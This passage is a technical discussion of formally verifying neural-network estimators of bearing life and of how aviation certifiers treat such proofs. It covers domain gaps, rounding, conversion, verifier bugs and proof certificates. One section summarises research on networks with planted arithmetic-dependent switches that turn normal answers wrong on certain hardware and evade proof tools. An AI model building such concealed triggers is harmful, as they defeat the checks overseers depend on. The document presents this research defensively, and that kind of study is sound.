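The published running times give only a rough idea of how long this would take. The Airbus networks had 330 ReLU units and 216 free inputs, and most points took a small fraction of a second. The Collins networks have at least 5,500 neurons, and a toggle query would double that. But the 2026 tools have handled much larger networks when the boxes were small. An engineer could measure the time on a few dozen windows before deciding how large to make the boxes.

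Some cases may remain open after the last step. In a deliberately difficult 2026 benchmark of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 problems unsolved. An engineer should report unsolved cases separately from proved ones. Smaller boxes, a longer time limit, or retraining the estimator to make proofs easier may settle them.

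## What a formal proof leaves uncovered

Even when a tool settles every case, its result applies only to the network file, property and domain that the engineer supplied. The estimator can still fail in service if the domain leaves out windows that occur in practice, if the property is too weak, or if the deployed program differs from the verified file. The tool may also contain a bug.

### Domains that are too small or too large

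Proofs over small boxes around recorded windows leave gaps. A new window lies in a box only if every entry is within tolerance of the matching recorded entry, so how often windows in service fall into the gaps depends on the number of entries. Suppose each of 380 entries independently has a 99% chance of being within tolerance. The chance that all 380 are is 0.99³⁸⁰, or about 2%. Real entries rise and fall together, so the true figure may be much higher. An engineer can measure it by checking what fraction of windows from new bearings fall inside at least one box.

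A large domain causes the opposite problem. Suppose the difference between the severe and mild predictions is

d = −10 + 40 · max(0, j − 0.5) hours,

where j is the largest rise in vibration between neighbouring time steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the domain lets each step take any value, j can reach 1 and d can reach +10, so the tool reports a counterexample. But if vibration in this machine never rises by more than 0.2 in one step, d is −10 on every window that can occur, and the engineer has rejected a good estimator. The steering study had a similar result, with bounds above the tolerance for a network that had kept its lane on every lap.

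The engineer can add the limit of 0.2 to the query. For a window of 20 steps, this takes 19 inequalities per sensor column, or 38 if the limit also applies to falls. A mixed-integer solver can use these inequalities directly, but a tool that propagates bounds over a plain box may have to ignore them. Its proofs would still be sound, but the false alarm would return.

The limit may also be wrong. If a piece of debris raises the vibration from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step, j is 0.8 and d is +2. This is a real violation, but it falls outside what the proof covers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation, so errors of this kind are hard to rule out.

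Running the deployed system reveals when live inputs fall outside the declared domain, where the proof does not apply. The software can compare each live window with the limits in the query, withhold the prediction if the window violates any limit, and log the window. The log shows how often inputs have left the declared domain, but it does not cover future windows.

### Properties that a useless estimator satisfies

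A proof tool would quickly confirm the ordered form with m = 0 for an estimator that always returns 100 hours. A large network can satisfy a property just as trivially, but less visibly. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built classifiers whose first layers replace each input x by

t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β).

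This equals t whenever x lies between α and β. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers for every input in the box, so its output is constant there regardless of its size or complexity. Four leading tools proved all five problems of this type in 4 to 6 seconds on average. A fifth tool did not support the networks' structure.

A mistake in the declared domain can make a property true for any estimator. If the engineer mixes up two limits and requires vibration to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, no input meets both conditions, so no counterexample can exist and the tool reports the property as proved. To check for this mistake, the engineer can delete the line that describes the violation and run the query again. If the tool still finds no input, the domain is empty.

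A property may also depend on the model's own estimate of the component's condition. The end-of-life property in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* limits the damage that the model estimates, so it does not cover a failure that the model does not detect.

The engineer has to fill this gap with accuracy on recorded data, and should measure it on the same windows as the proofs. For classifiers, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses "verified robust accuracy", the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. For a life estimator, the equivalent is the share of windows with both a proof and a prediction within, say, 10 hours of the recorded life. Separate totals give only a range for this share. If 9,000 of 10,000 windows have a proof and 8,000 have an accurate prediction, between 7,000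 and 8,000 have both.

Operators can tell that an estimator is useless once enough bearings have reached the end of their lives. They learn less if mechanics replace most bearings early, because nobody knows how long those bearings would have lasted.

### Rounding in the deployed program

Most proof tools treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to show that precision matters, since the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

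With m = 0, even a tiny rounding error can violate the ordered form. If the exact prediction is 100 hours under both conditions, rounding may raise the prediction for the severe condition to 100.000008 hours. The excess of about 0.03 seconds has no practical importance, but it fails a strict comparison. The engineer can allow a small tolerance or prove a slightly stronger property. If rounding changes each prediction by at most ρ hours, proving the margin m + 2ρ for the exact network guarantees the margin m for the deployed one.

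#### How large the errors can get

Murray tested whether rounding invalidates certificates for image classifiers. The certifier calculates how fast the leading class's lead can shrink as the image changes, and certifies an image if the lead is large enough to survive any change of a given size. Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, which computes in exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too.

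Murray ran three networks in single precision and searched for certified images with a nearby image that the network classified differently. The search found examples for all three, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size, far below the usual 0.14 to 0.3. At the usual sizes, it found no counterexample to the certificate of any ordinary test image.

Murray then altered the networks. In the one that recognises handwritten digits, he added a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and removed its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search now found a counterexample at the usual size. Similar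 changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the total. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

The remedy in the same paper is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and to require a correspondingly larger lead. This method rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and on most networks it rejected few certificates overall. The implementation handles only fully connected networks, so it could not check a convolutional life estimator.

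#### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues planted faults that depend on how the computer does arithmetic. They gave the network a unit that sums fixed numbers such as 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The rounded sum depends on the precision or the order of addition, and the network uses it to switch between normal and wrong answers. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

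Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known proof tools on the networks. All ten missed the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of the three switches that depend on order. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a switch, so the result matters mainly when an engineer verifies a network from a supplier who might have tampered with it. The researchers do not offer a tool that closes this gap. They expect that one would need a deterministic computer, and that the proof would have to reproduce that computer's precision, rounding and order of operations exactly.

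Another option is to verify the program code, rounding included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems, with poor results. ESBMC in its basic configuration gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

A toggle test on the deployed program includes the program's rounding if the engineer uses the same hardware, libraries and batch size as in service. Such tests would expose the switches planted by Szász and colleagues almost immediately, because nearly every answer is wrong once a switch is active. But they could easily miss false certificates like Murray's, which affected few inputs and took a directed search to find.

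### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a reported counterexample is real. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs fell outside the query's limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can hold on the original domain but fail on the slightly larger one.

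The estimator f(v, c) from the earlier sections is an example. It satisfies the ordered form with m = 0 for v from 0 to 0.75, and the difference between the two predictions reaches zero at v = 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the inputs, a tool could submit v = 0.7501 as a counterexample, because the severe prediction there is 0.004 hours longer. One tool could then have proved the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have had to accept both answers.

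In 2026 the organisers therefore stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and sorted the results by output:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the query exactly | Meets the query exactly | Full points; tools that reported a proof receive a penalty |
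| Meets the query exactly | Misses by at most 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but no penalty for tools that reported a proof |
| Misses the query | Any | Not a valid counterexample |

The middle class exists because a tool and the reference program may add numbers in a different order and so reach different verdicts on an output very near the limit. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding. Using the same software version each time makes the verdict repeatable, but another version might give a different verdict on a borderline input.

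An engineer with a specific product can use the deployed system as the reference, which is better than the one the competition has. Running the toggle test on that system with the reported window as input shows whether it violates the property there. If it does not, the counterexample may still indicate that the estimator has almost no margin at that window.

### Processing outside the verified file

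The file that a proof tool checks is rarely the whole program. Developers usually train a network in one software library and convert it to the ONNX file format for the tool. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified, and point out that a proof about the converted network does not automatically apply to the original. ONNX also has no formal definition of what its operations compute. In 2024 a working group began writing one for safety-related uses, but Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date. They recommend recording the ONNX version with every proof, since a file's meaning can depend on the version.

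Normalisation often causes trouble. Suppose f(v, c) takes vibration as a fraction of 10 millimetres per second, and a tool has proved the ordered form for v up to 0.5. A later software update divides by 5 instead of 10. A bearing that vibrates at 4.5 millimetres per second now produces v = 0.9 instead of 0.45, and the severe prediction is 6 hours longer than the mild one. The proof is still correct, but the network now receives inputs outside the proof's domain. Shifting and scaling are weighted sums, so the developer can build them into the network's first layer, and the proof then applies to inputs in the sensor's units.

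Quantisation changes the network itself by replacing its weights with small integers, which developers often do to save memory and time. Suppose three paths through a network contribute +25.6, +25.6 and −51.4 hours when conditions turn severe, a total of −0.2. Rounded to whole numbers, they contribute +26, +26 and −51, and severe conditions now lengthen the prediction by an hour. A proof about the original network therefore establishes little about the integer version unless the developer can bound the difference between them. Methods exist for proving properties of the quantised network directly, and such a proof can avoid much of the floating-point rounding problem because integer addition gives the same result in any order.

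The hardware and its libraries can also introduce differences. Cordeiro and colleagues list programs that merge layers while running, or choose among several algorithms for the same convolution depending on the load. They cite one study that found a 6% difference in accuracy in an entire image-recognition system, including camera noise and image processing.

Running the complete deployed system helps most with finding differences between it and the verified file. The engineer can send recorded sensor data through both and compare the predictions. A wrong scale factor, such as 5 instead of 10, would show up in the first few windows, but an error in a rarely used branch of the preprocessing code may remain hidden. Regulators treat checking the implemented model as a separate step.

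### Bugs in the proof tool

A proof tool is a large program that developers optimise for speed. A false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample, because it provides no input to test on the estimator.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verification tools for false proofs. It uses properties with known counterexamples, so any tool that reports one as proved is wrong. Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct answers nearby. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong searches could not find, including a search with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each.

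The benchmark exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine properties as proved when they split on the network's units. Both tools used a software library that mishandled average pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its mean. The library wrongly assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap. An engineer could not have caught this error by comparing the two tools' results. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, though its developers suspect the way it works with an external solver.

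VNN-COMP has since adopted problems of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in the competition's version is false, so a reported proof probably indicates a bug.

Troxell and colleagues tested tools for both kinds of error, using networks whose correct answers they could derive mathematically. When they set the allowed change to 99.9% of the size at which a network fails, several tools reported violations that do not exist. When they set it above that size, a popular tool reported false proofs because it mishandled conditions joined by "or", an error its developers also corrected.

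In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect result each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. These totals include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a counterexample, so not every incorrect result is a false proof.

#### Certificates that another program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes mature verifiers as complex, multi-platform libraries that are close to infeasible to verify directly. Some verifiers instead record their proofs in certificates that a much simpler program can check.

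For example, take f(v, c) with v from 0 to 0.7. As before, the difference between the severe and mild predictions is −10 if the ReLU unit in the severe copy is off and 40v − 30 if it is on, so only the second case could give a counterexample. Multiplying v ≤ 0.7 by 40 gives 40v ≤ 28, so the difference in that case is at most −2. The certificate lists the two cases and the multiplier 40. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

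*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes such certificates in a standard format. An independent checker that uses exact arithmetic accepted more than 99% of them. On 180 queries about collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, the parallel version of PICID proved 110 properties. The checker accepted 98 of those certificates, found a gap in one and ran out of time or memory on 11. On another benchmark, PICID reported a false property as proved, but its certificate contained gaps at the steps that may have caused the error.

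Producing and checking certificates takes a lot of time. In the collision-avoidance test, PICID took about ten minutes per proof on average, and the checker took another 17 minutes. NeuralSAT proved 135 properties on the same queries, in 76 seconds on average, but its own checker could confirm certificates for only 58 of them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that producing certificates adds overhead because they take up a lot of memory and because the verifier has to switch off optimisations that it cannot justify in a certificate. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary proof steps, which reduced certificate size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer.

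The largest networks in the PICID tests had 1,024 neurons, far fewer than the Collins bearing-life networks. PICID's certificates do not cover its first step, which simplifies the query. They also apply to a network that computes with real numbers, so they do not address rounding. The checker could also contain bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a checker with formal guarantees of its own, but according to Isac and colleagues it lacks support for basic optimisations and so works only for small networks.

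Running the deployed estimator can expose a false proof only if a test hits a violation, and the counterexamples in SoundnessBench show how hard violations can be to find. The check is still worth making because it takes little effort. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, detects errors in its own code by comparing sample runs of the network with the limits it has calculated. An engineer can do a similar check from outside the tool by running a few thousand toggle tests within the proved domain. If one fails by more than rounding can explain, either the tool is wrong or the deployed estimator is not the one it verified.

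## What certification of safety-critical systems asks for

The applicant, the company that wants approval for an aircraft system, must show an aviation authority that the system meets the safety rules. The evidence the applicant needs depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Authorities have written objectives for machine-learning systems that relate to operating-condition properties, but most of these are still guidance or proposals.

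### Why the usual evidence says little about a network

For ordinary airborne software, applicants normally follow DO-178C, a standard that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have: level A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none.

DO-178C relies heavily on traceability and structural coverage. Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests run. Level D has no structural coverage requirement. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, and level B adds every outcome of every decision. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome independently. If tests written from the requirements never reach a line of code,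 either a requirement is missing or the code does something unintended.

Neither kind of evidence works for a trained network. Structural coverage fails because almost any input runs the whole program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

Traceability fails because training sets the weights. In the one-ReLU estimator from the earlier sections, the wrong response at high vibration comes from the numbers 40 and 1.5. A reader can find the fault in a formula this short, but not among 60,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement.

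### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", set out in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The term covers all planned and systematic actions taken to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust.

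The applicant first writes requirements for the component and defines its ODD. It then collects data that cover the ODD, trains the model and verifies it on separate test data. Next, it converts the model into a program for the target computer and verifies that program too. EASA calls this program the inference model, and conventional standards such as DO-178C still apply to writing it.

The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person under full human oversight (Level 2). These levels are largely independent of how much harm a failure could cause, so a system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical.

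Several objectives concern the behavior of the model:

| Objective | What the applicant should verify | Methods EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Behavior of the trained model against its requirements | Requirements-based tests "recommended" |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | Cases with input fluctuations such as sensor noise, including edge and corner cases |
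| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model "in adverse conditions" | Test cases, including adversarial inputs and inputs outside the ODD; formal methods "promising" |
| IMP-06 | That conversion has not "adversely altered the defined model properties" | Specific methods, such as formal methods, "expected to be necessary" |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Stability and robustness of the inference model | Cases similar to those for the trained model |
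| IMP-11 | Behavior of the inference model inside the complete component | Requirements-based tests "necessary" |

None of these objectives mentions switching an operating condition. LM-12 comes closest, but it deals with fluctuations such as sensor noise. An operating-condition property therefore becomes part of the process only if the applicant writes it as a requirement. LM-10 and IMP-11 then apply, and EASA anticipates tests for both but does not ask for a proof of the requirement. An applicant could offer toggle tests as evidence for the ordered form, with an analysis showing that the test cases cover the requirement.

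To meet another objective, LM-16, the applicant must evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters, which is the pairwise coverage described earlier. The tests therefore need not include a change of load within a window unless the applicant treats the load at each time step as a separate parameter.

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but adds that they appear "limited to local evaluations". In its example, which is falsification rather than proof, a solver finds inputs that mislead the model, and developers add them to the training data. The tools have since improved, and by 2026 some could also prove or disprove global properties of small control networks.

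The implementation objectives address some gaps between a proof and the deployed program. For IMP-11, the applicant tests the component on the target computer and again inside its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors. IMP-07 requires an analysis of differences between the training and verification platforms, such as different mathematical libraries. The applicant can skip this analysis if it verifies all the model's properties on the target computer.

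#### Bounds on performance with new data

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform in service than in development. One bound in the concept paper has the form

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model family is. Suppose d is 60,000, the number of parameters in the smallest Collins network, which is probably too low. To guarantee that the error rate rises by less than 10 percentage points, the developer would need about 44 million independent training windows. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large.

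Bounds from separate test data avoid this problem. With Hoeffding's inequality, 150 test windows are enough for the same 10 points at 95% confidence, if the windows are independent.

EASA leaves the choice of method largely to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting these objectives.

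### ForMuLA and MLEAP

In ForMuLA, the joint project on bearing life, EASA and Collins looked for ways to use formal methods in learning assurance. Cofer's list of the project's goals includes proposing formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance and positioning Collins as a technology leader, so Collins had an interest in a favorable result.

EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behavior for a set of key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle machine-learning applications at scale, especially models with many inputs. The ForMuLA report recommends no specific tool. The 2026 competition results suggest that much of this scaling problem has since been solved for the local properties in the Collins benchmark, but not for proofs over a whole ODD.

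The estimator in ForMuLA supported maintenance on the ground, so the project did not test whether an authority would accept such evidence for advice given in flight.

EASA planned to use ForMuLA's results in MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. The project's final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers data quality, generalisation and robustness. The researchers worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

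Their findings on statistical methods were mixed. Some measures used in generalisation bounds correlated negatively with generalisation, so a model with a better score could perform worse on new data. No method they tested could determine on its own whether a dataset was complete and representative, and all required expert analysis. An applicant's claim to have covered "the whole ODD" will therefore depend partly on judgement.

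### When a proof may replace a test

DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It allows proofs to replace some tests of ordinary software under several conditions:

- The notation for the program and its requirements must have a precise mathematical meaning. The ONNX format lacks a formal definition, so an applicant would have to supply one for the operations in its network.
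- The method must be sound, and the applicant has to justify this.
- The applicant must state and justify every assumption, such as exact arithmetic or a limit on how fast vibration can rise.
- A proof about the source code can replace tests of the executable program only if the applicant shows that compilation preserves the property. Some tests on the target computer remain necessary.
- Where proofs replace the tests behind structural coverage, the applicant must show that they cover each requirement completely and that the set of requirements is complete. It must also look for unintended data flows and unneeded code.

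Completeness is the hardest condition for a trained estimator to meet. The ordered form alone is far from complete, since even a constant estimator can satisfy it. A complete set of requirements would have to define an acceptable prediction for every window, and developers train a network because they lack such a definition. DO-333 is therefore better suited to proving a particular requirement than to replacing all tests of a network.

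The applicant must also qualify the proof tool (show that it is reliable enough for this use) unless someone verifies its output by other means. If proofs replace other checks, the qualification is stricter at levels A and B than at C and D. Qualifying a large verifier would be difficult, given the bugs described in the previous section. Proof certificates may make this easier, because the applicant could instead qualify the much smaller program that checks them.

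A more recent international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), deals specifically with neural networks. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. One of these properties is sensitivity, or how much the output can vary over a given set of inputs. A limit on sensitivity to the condition column could support the invariant form, but not the ordered form, which also depends on the direction in which the output changes.

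ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a voluntary standard for all industries. EASA's definition of robustness includes unusual inputs and inputs outside the operational design domain, and the MLEAP Consortium warns that it can differ from the definition in ISO/IEC standards. An applicant who follows the ISO method still has to check the results against EASA's objectives.

### Rules and proposals at the end of 2026

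EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

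EASA is also revising the concept paper. Proposed Issue 3, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

Meanwhile, EASA handles applications case by case. Its *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023) mentions certification projects that already use EASA's concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements for a single product.

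The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly developing a process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It could become for machine learning what DO-178C is for ordinary software. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that its first release was planned for mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA worried that the standard might arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objected that the draft focused on the development process instead of the deployed model.

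The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a model: precision, behavior, expected error, confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. Sensitivity here means how the output changes when an input changes, so an applicant could state an operating-condition property as a sensitivity requirement.

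An early FAA project concerned a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot always makes the decision. Collins described the network's design and ODD, its training data and training process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance in an Issue Paper, a document that settles new certification questions for a particular project.

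The FAA also sponsors research on level A. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway's centre line after touchdown, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They write that existing standards may not be adequate for such systems, and base their safety argument on three "Overarching Properties" called intent, correctness and innocuity. For a life estimator, intent would include whether the ordered form matches the physics of bearings. Correctness would include whether the estimator satisfies that form, and innocuity would include whether any additional behavior could cause harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance, but the research report is not FAA policy.

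| Document | Status | What it means for an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Accepted by EASA and the FAA | The usual route for software; another method needs the authority's agreement |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Applies when EASA uses it in a project |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Indicates future expectations |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, awaiting EASA's responses in September 2026 | Not yet binding |
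| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in 2025, with release planned for mid-2026 | Needs recognition from the authorities to serve as a means of compliance |
| FAA Issue Paper on cruising altitudes | Agreed for one project | A precedent at level D |
| Overarching Properties | Research | A possible alternative to existing standards |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published voluntary standard | A source of methods |

### How the evidence rises with criticality

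In a 2023 talk, Cofer proposed matching evidence to risk. At level D, the authority would treat the network as a black box and ask mainly for tests against its requirements. The applicant might also have to describe the ODD, the training and verification data, and the basic architecture. The cruising-altitude project later took much the same approach.

Cofer would allow networks with a simple ODD in applications up to level A. Such a network takes a small number of sensor readings, each with a defined minimum and maximum, so images are excluded. At levels A to C, the applicant would follow a full learning-assurance process and also justify the claim that the network has no unintended behavior. They could do this with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense training and test data. Cofer thought complex networks could not yet meet these demands.

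| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Evidence in Cofer's proposal | EASA's initial position in Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | Black-box tests and basic documentation | Open to applications |
| C | Major | Simple networks only: learning assurance, plus proof, mathematical argument or very dense testing | Open to applications that use supervised learning |
| B | Hazardous | Same as level C | Not accepted |
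| A | Catastrophic | Same as level C | Not accepted |

EASA is stricter at levels A and B, where it excludes even small networks. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for some of the more difficult objectives, and says it will reconsider as experience grows. Cofer argues that for a small network, an applicant may be able to show that no unintended behavior exists. Christensen and colleagues' exhaustive checks of collision-avoidance networks support this argument, at least for the listed inputs.

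More tests cannot replace a proof at level A, because demonstrating a failure rate near one in a billion hours would take far too long. Failures at level D have milder effects, so a higher failure rate is tolerable and a realistic amount of testing can provide useful evidence.

### One estimator in two uses

Suppose an airline has a bearing-life estimator that takes 400 numbers as input, and its engineers have adopted the ordered form with m = 0 as a requirement. The engineers want to use the estimator for maintenance planning and later for advice to pilots. The levels below are assumptions, since a safety assessment of the complete system has to determine them.

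#### Maintenance planning

If mechanics use the predictions only to decide which bearings to inspect first, and still inspect every bearing on schedule, a wrong prediction mostly changes the order of their work. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Tests are reasonable evidence here. Engineers can run toggle tests on all recorded windows, add condition changes inside the window, scale the vibration up to the limits of the ODD, and finish with a gradient search for violations. If the recordings come from 300 independent bearings and no unmodified window fails, the chance that a new bearing produces a violation is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

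The airline may later want to skip inspections when the predicted life is long. Nobody would then check those predictions independently. EASA suggests qualifying a tool used this way to a level that matches the risk. The engineers should therefore add local proofs around recorded windows, measure how many new windows fall outside the proved boxes, and schedule an inspection whenever a window falls outside them.

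#### Advice in flight

Now suppose that pilots use the predicted life to decide whether to continue a long flight over water. If a separate vibration alarm would warn them in time, the assessment might find that a wrong prediction has only a minor effect. The evidence for level D could then resemble that for maintenance planning, plus tests on the aircraft's own computer with its sensors connected.

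If the pilots rely on the prediction itself, the effect could be major, which means level C. Local proofs would leave most of the ODD unchecked, and a proof over all 400 inputs is probably out of reach for an ordinary network. The engineers have better options if they change the design:

- They can reduce the window to four summary numbers, such as mean vibration and peak temperature, plus one condition input. A grid with 100 points for each summary number needs 100 million toggle tests, or about two and a half hours at 46 microseconds per run. A proof tool may also be able to cover the whole range of so small a network.
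- They can build the network to be monotone in the condition column, which also covers condition changes within the window. They still have to show that the deployed program preserves the property.
- They can use the rule from the section on the toggle test, which returns the smaller of the two predictions when conditions have been severe throughout the window. This takes a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can trace to the requirement and test under DO-178C.

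The last option does not cover conditions that change within the window. The engineers would still need the other level C evidence, including evidence of accuracy, stability and robustness. EASA's concept paper does not allow a lower assurance level for parts of a machine-learning component, so the engineers could not use the extra code to justify weaker evidence for the network.

If the assessment found that a wrong prediction could have hazardous or catastrophic effects, the network would need level B or A. EASA would not initially accept the application under Issue 2, even with a proof of the ordered form.
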